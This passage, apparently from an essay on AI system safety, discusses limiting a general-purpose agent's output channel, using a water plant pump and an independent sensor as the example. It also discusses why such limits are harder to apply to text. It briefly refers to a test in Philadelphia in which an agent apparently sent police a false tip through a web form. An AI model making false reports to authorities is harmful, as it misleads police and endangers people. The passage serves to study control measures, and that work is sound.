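A third option is to leave the agent general and limit the ways its output can take effect. A general-purpose agent at the water plant could read weather reports, search for research on wildfires and write its own forecasting program. If it can only send the pump a number between 0 and 5, and the outlet valve has its own sensor, most of the earlier fault tree still applies. The engineers don't need to know how the agent arrived at the number, as long as it has no other way to affect the pump, the valve or the sensor.

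This works for chlorine because a simple instrument can detect the hazard, but it works less well for text. In the Philadelphia test, software could have enforced a rule against submitting any form, and the police would not have received the false tip. A rule that allowed forms but prohibited false statements to the police would have required something that could recognise what the page was for and whether the statement was true. That would probably be another model, and somebody would have to measure how often both models were wrong on the same pages.
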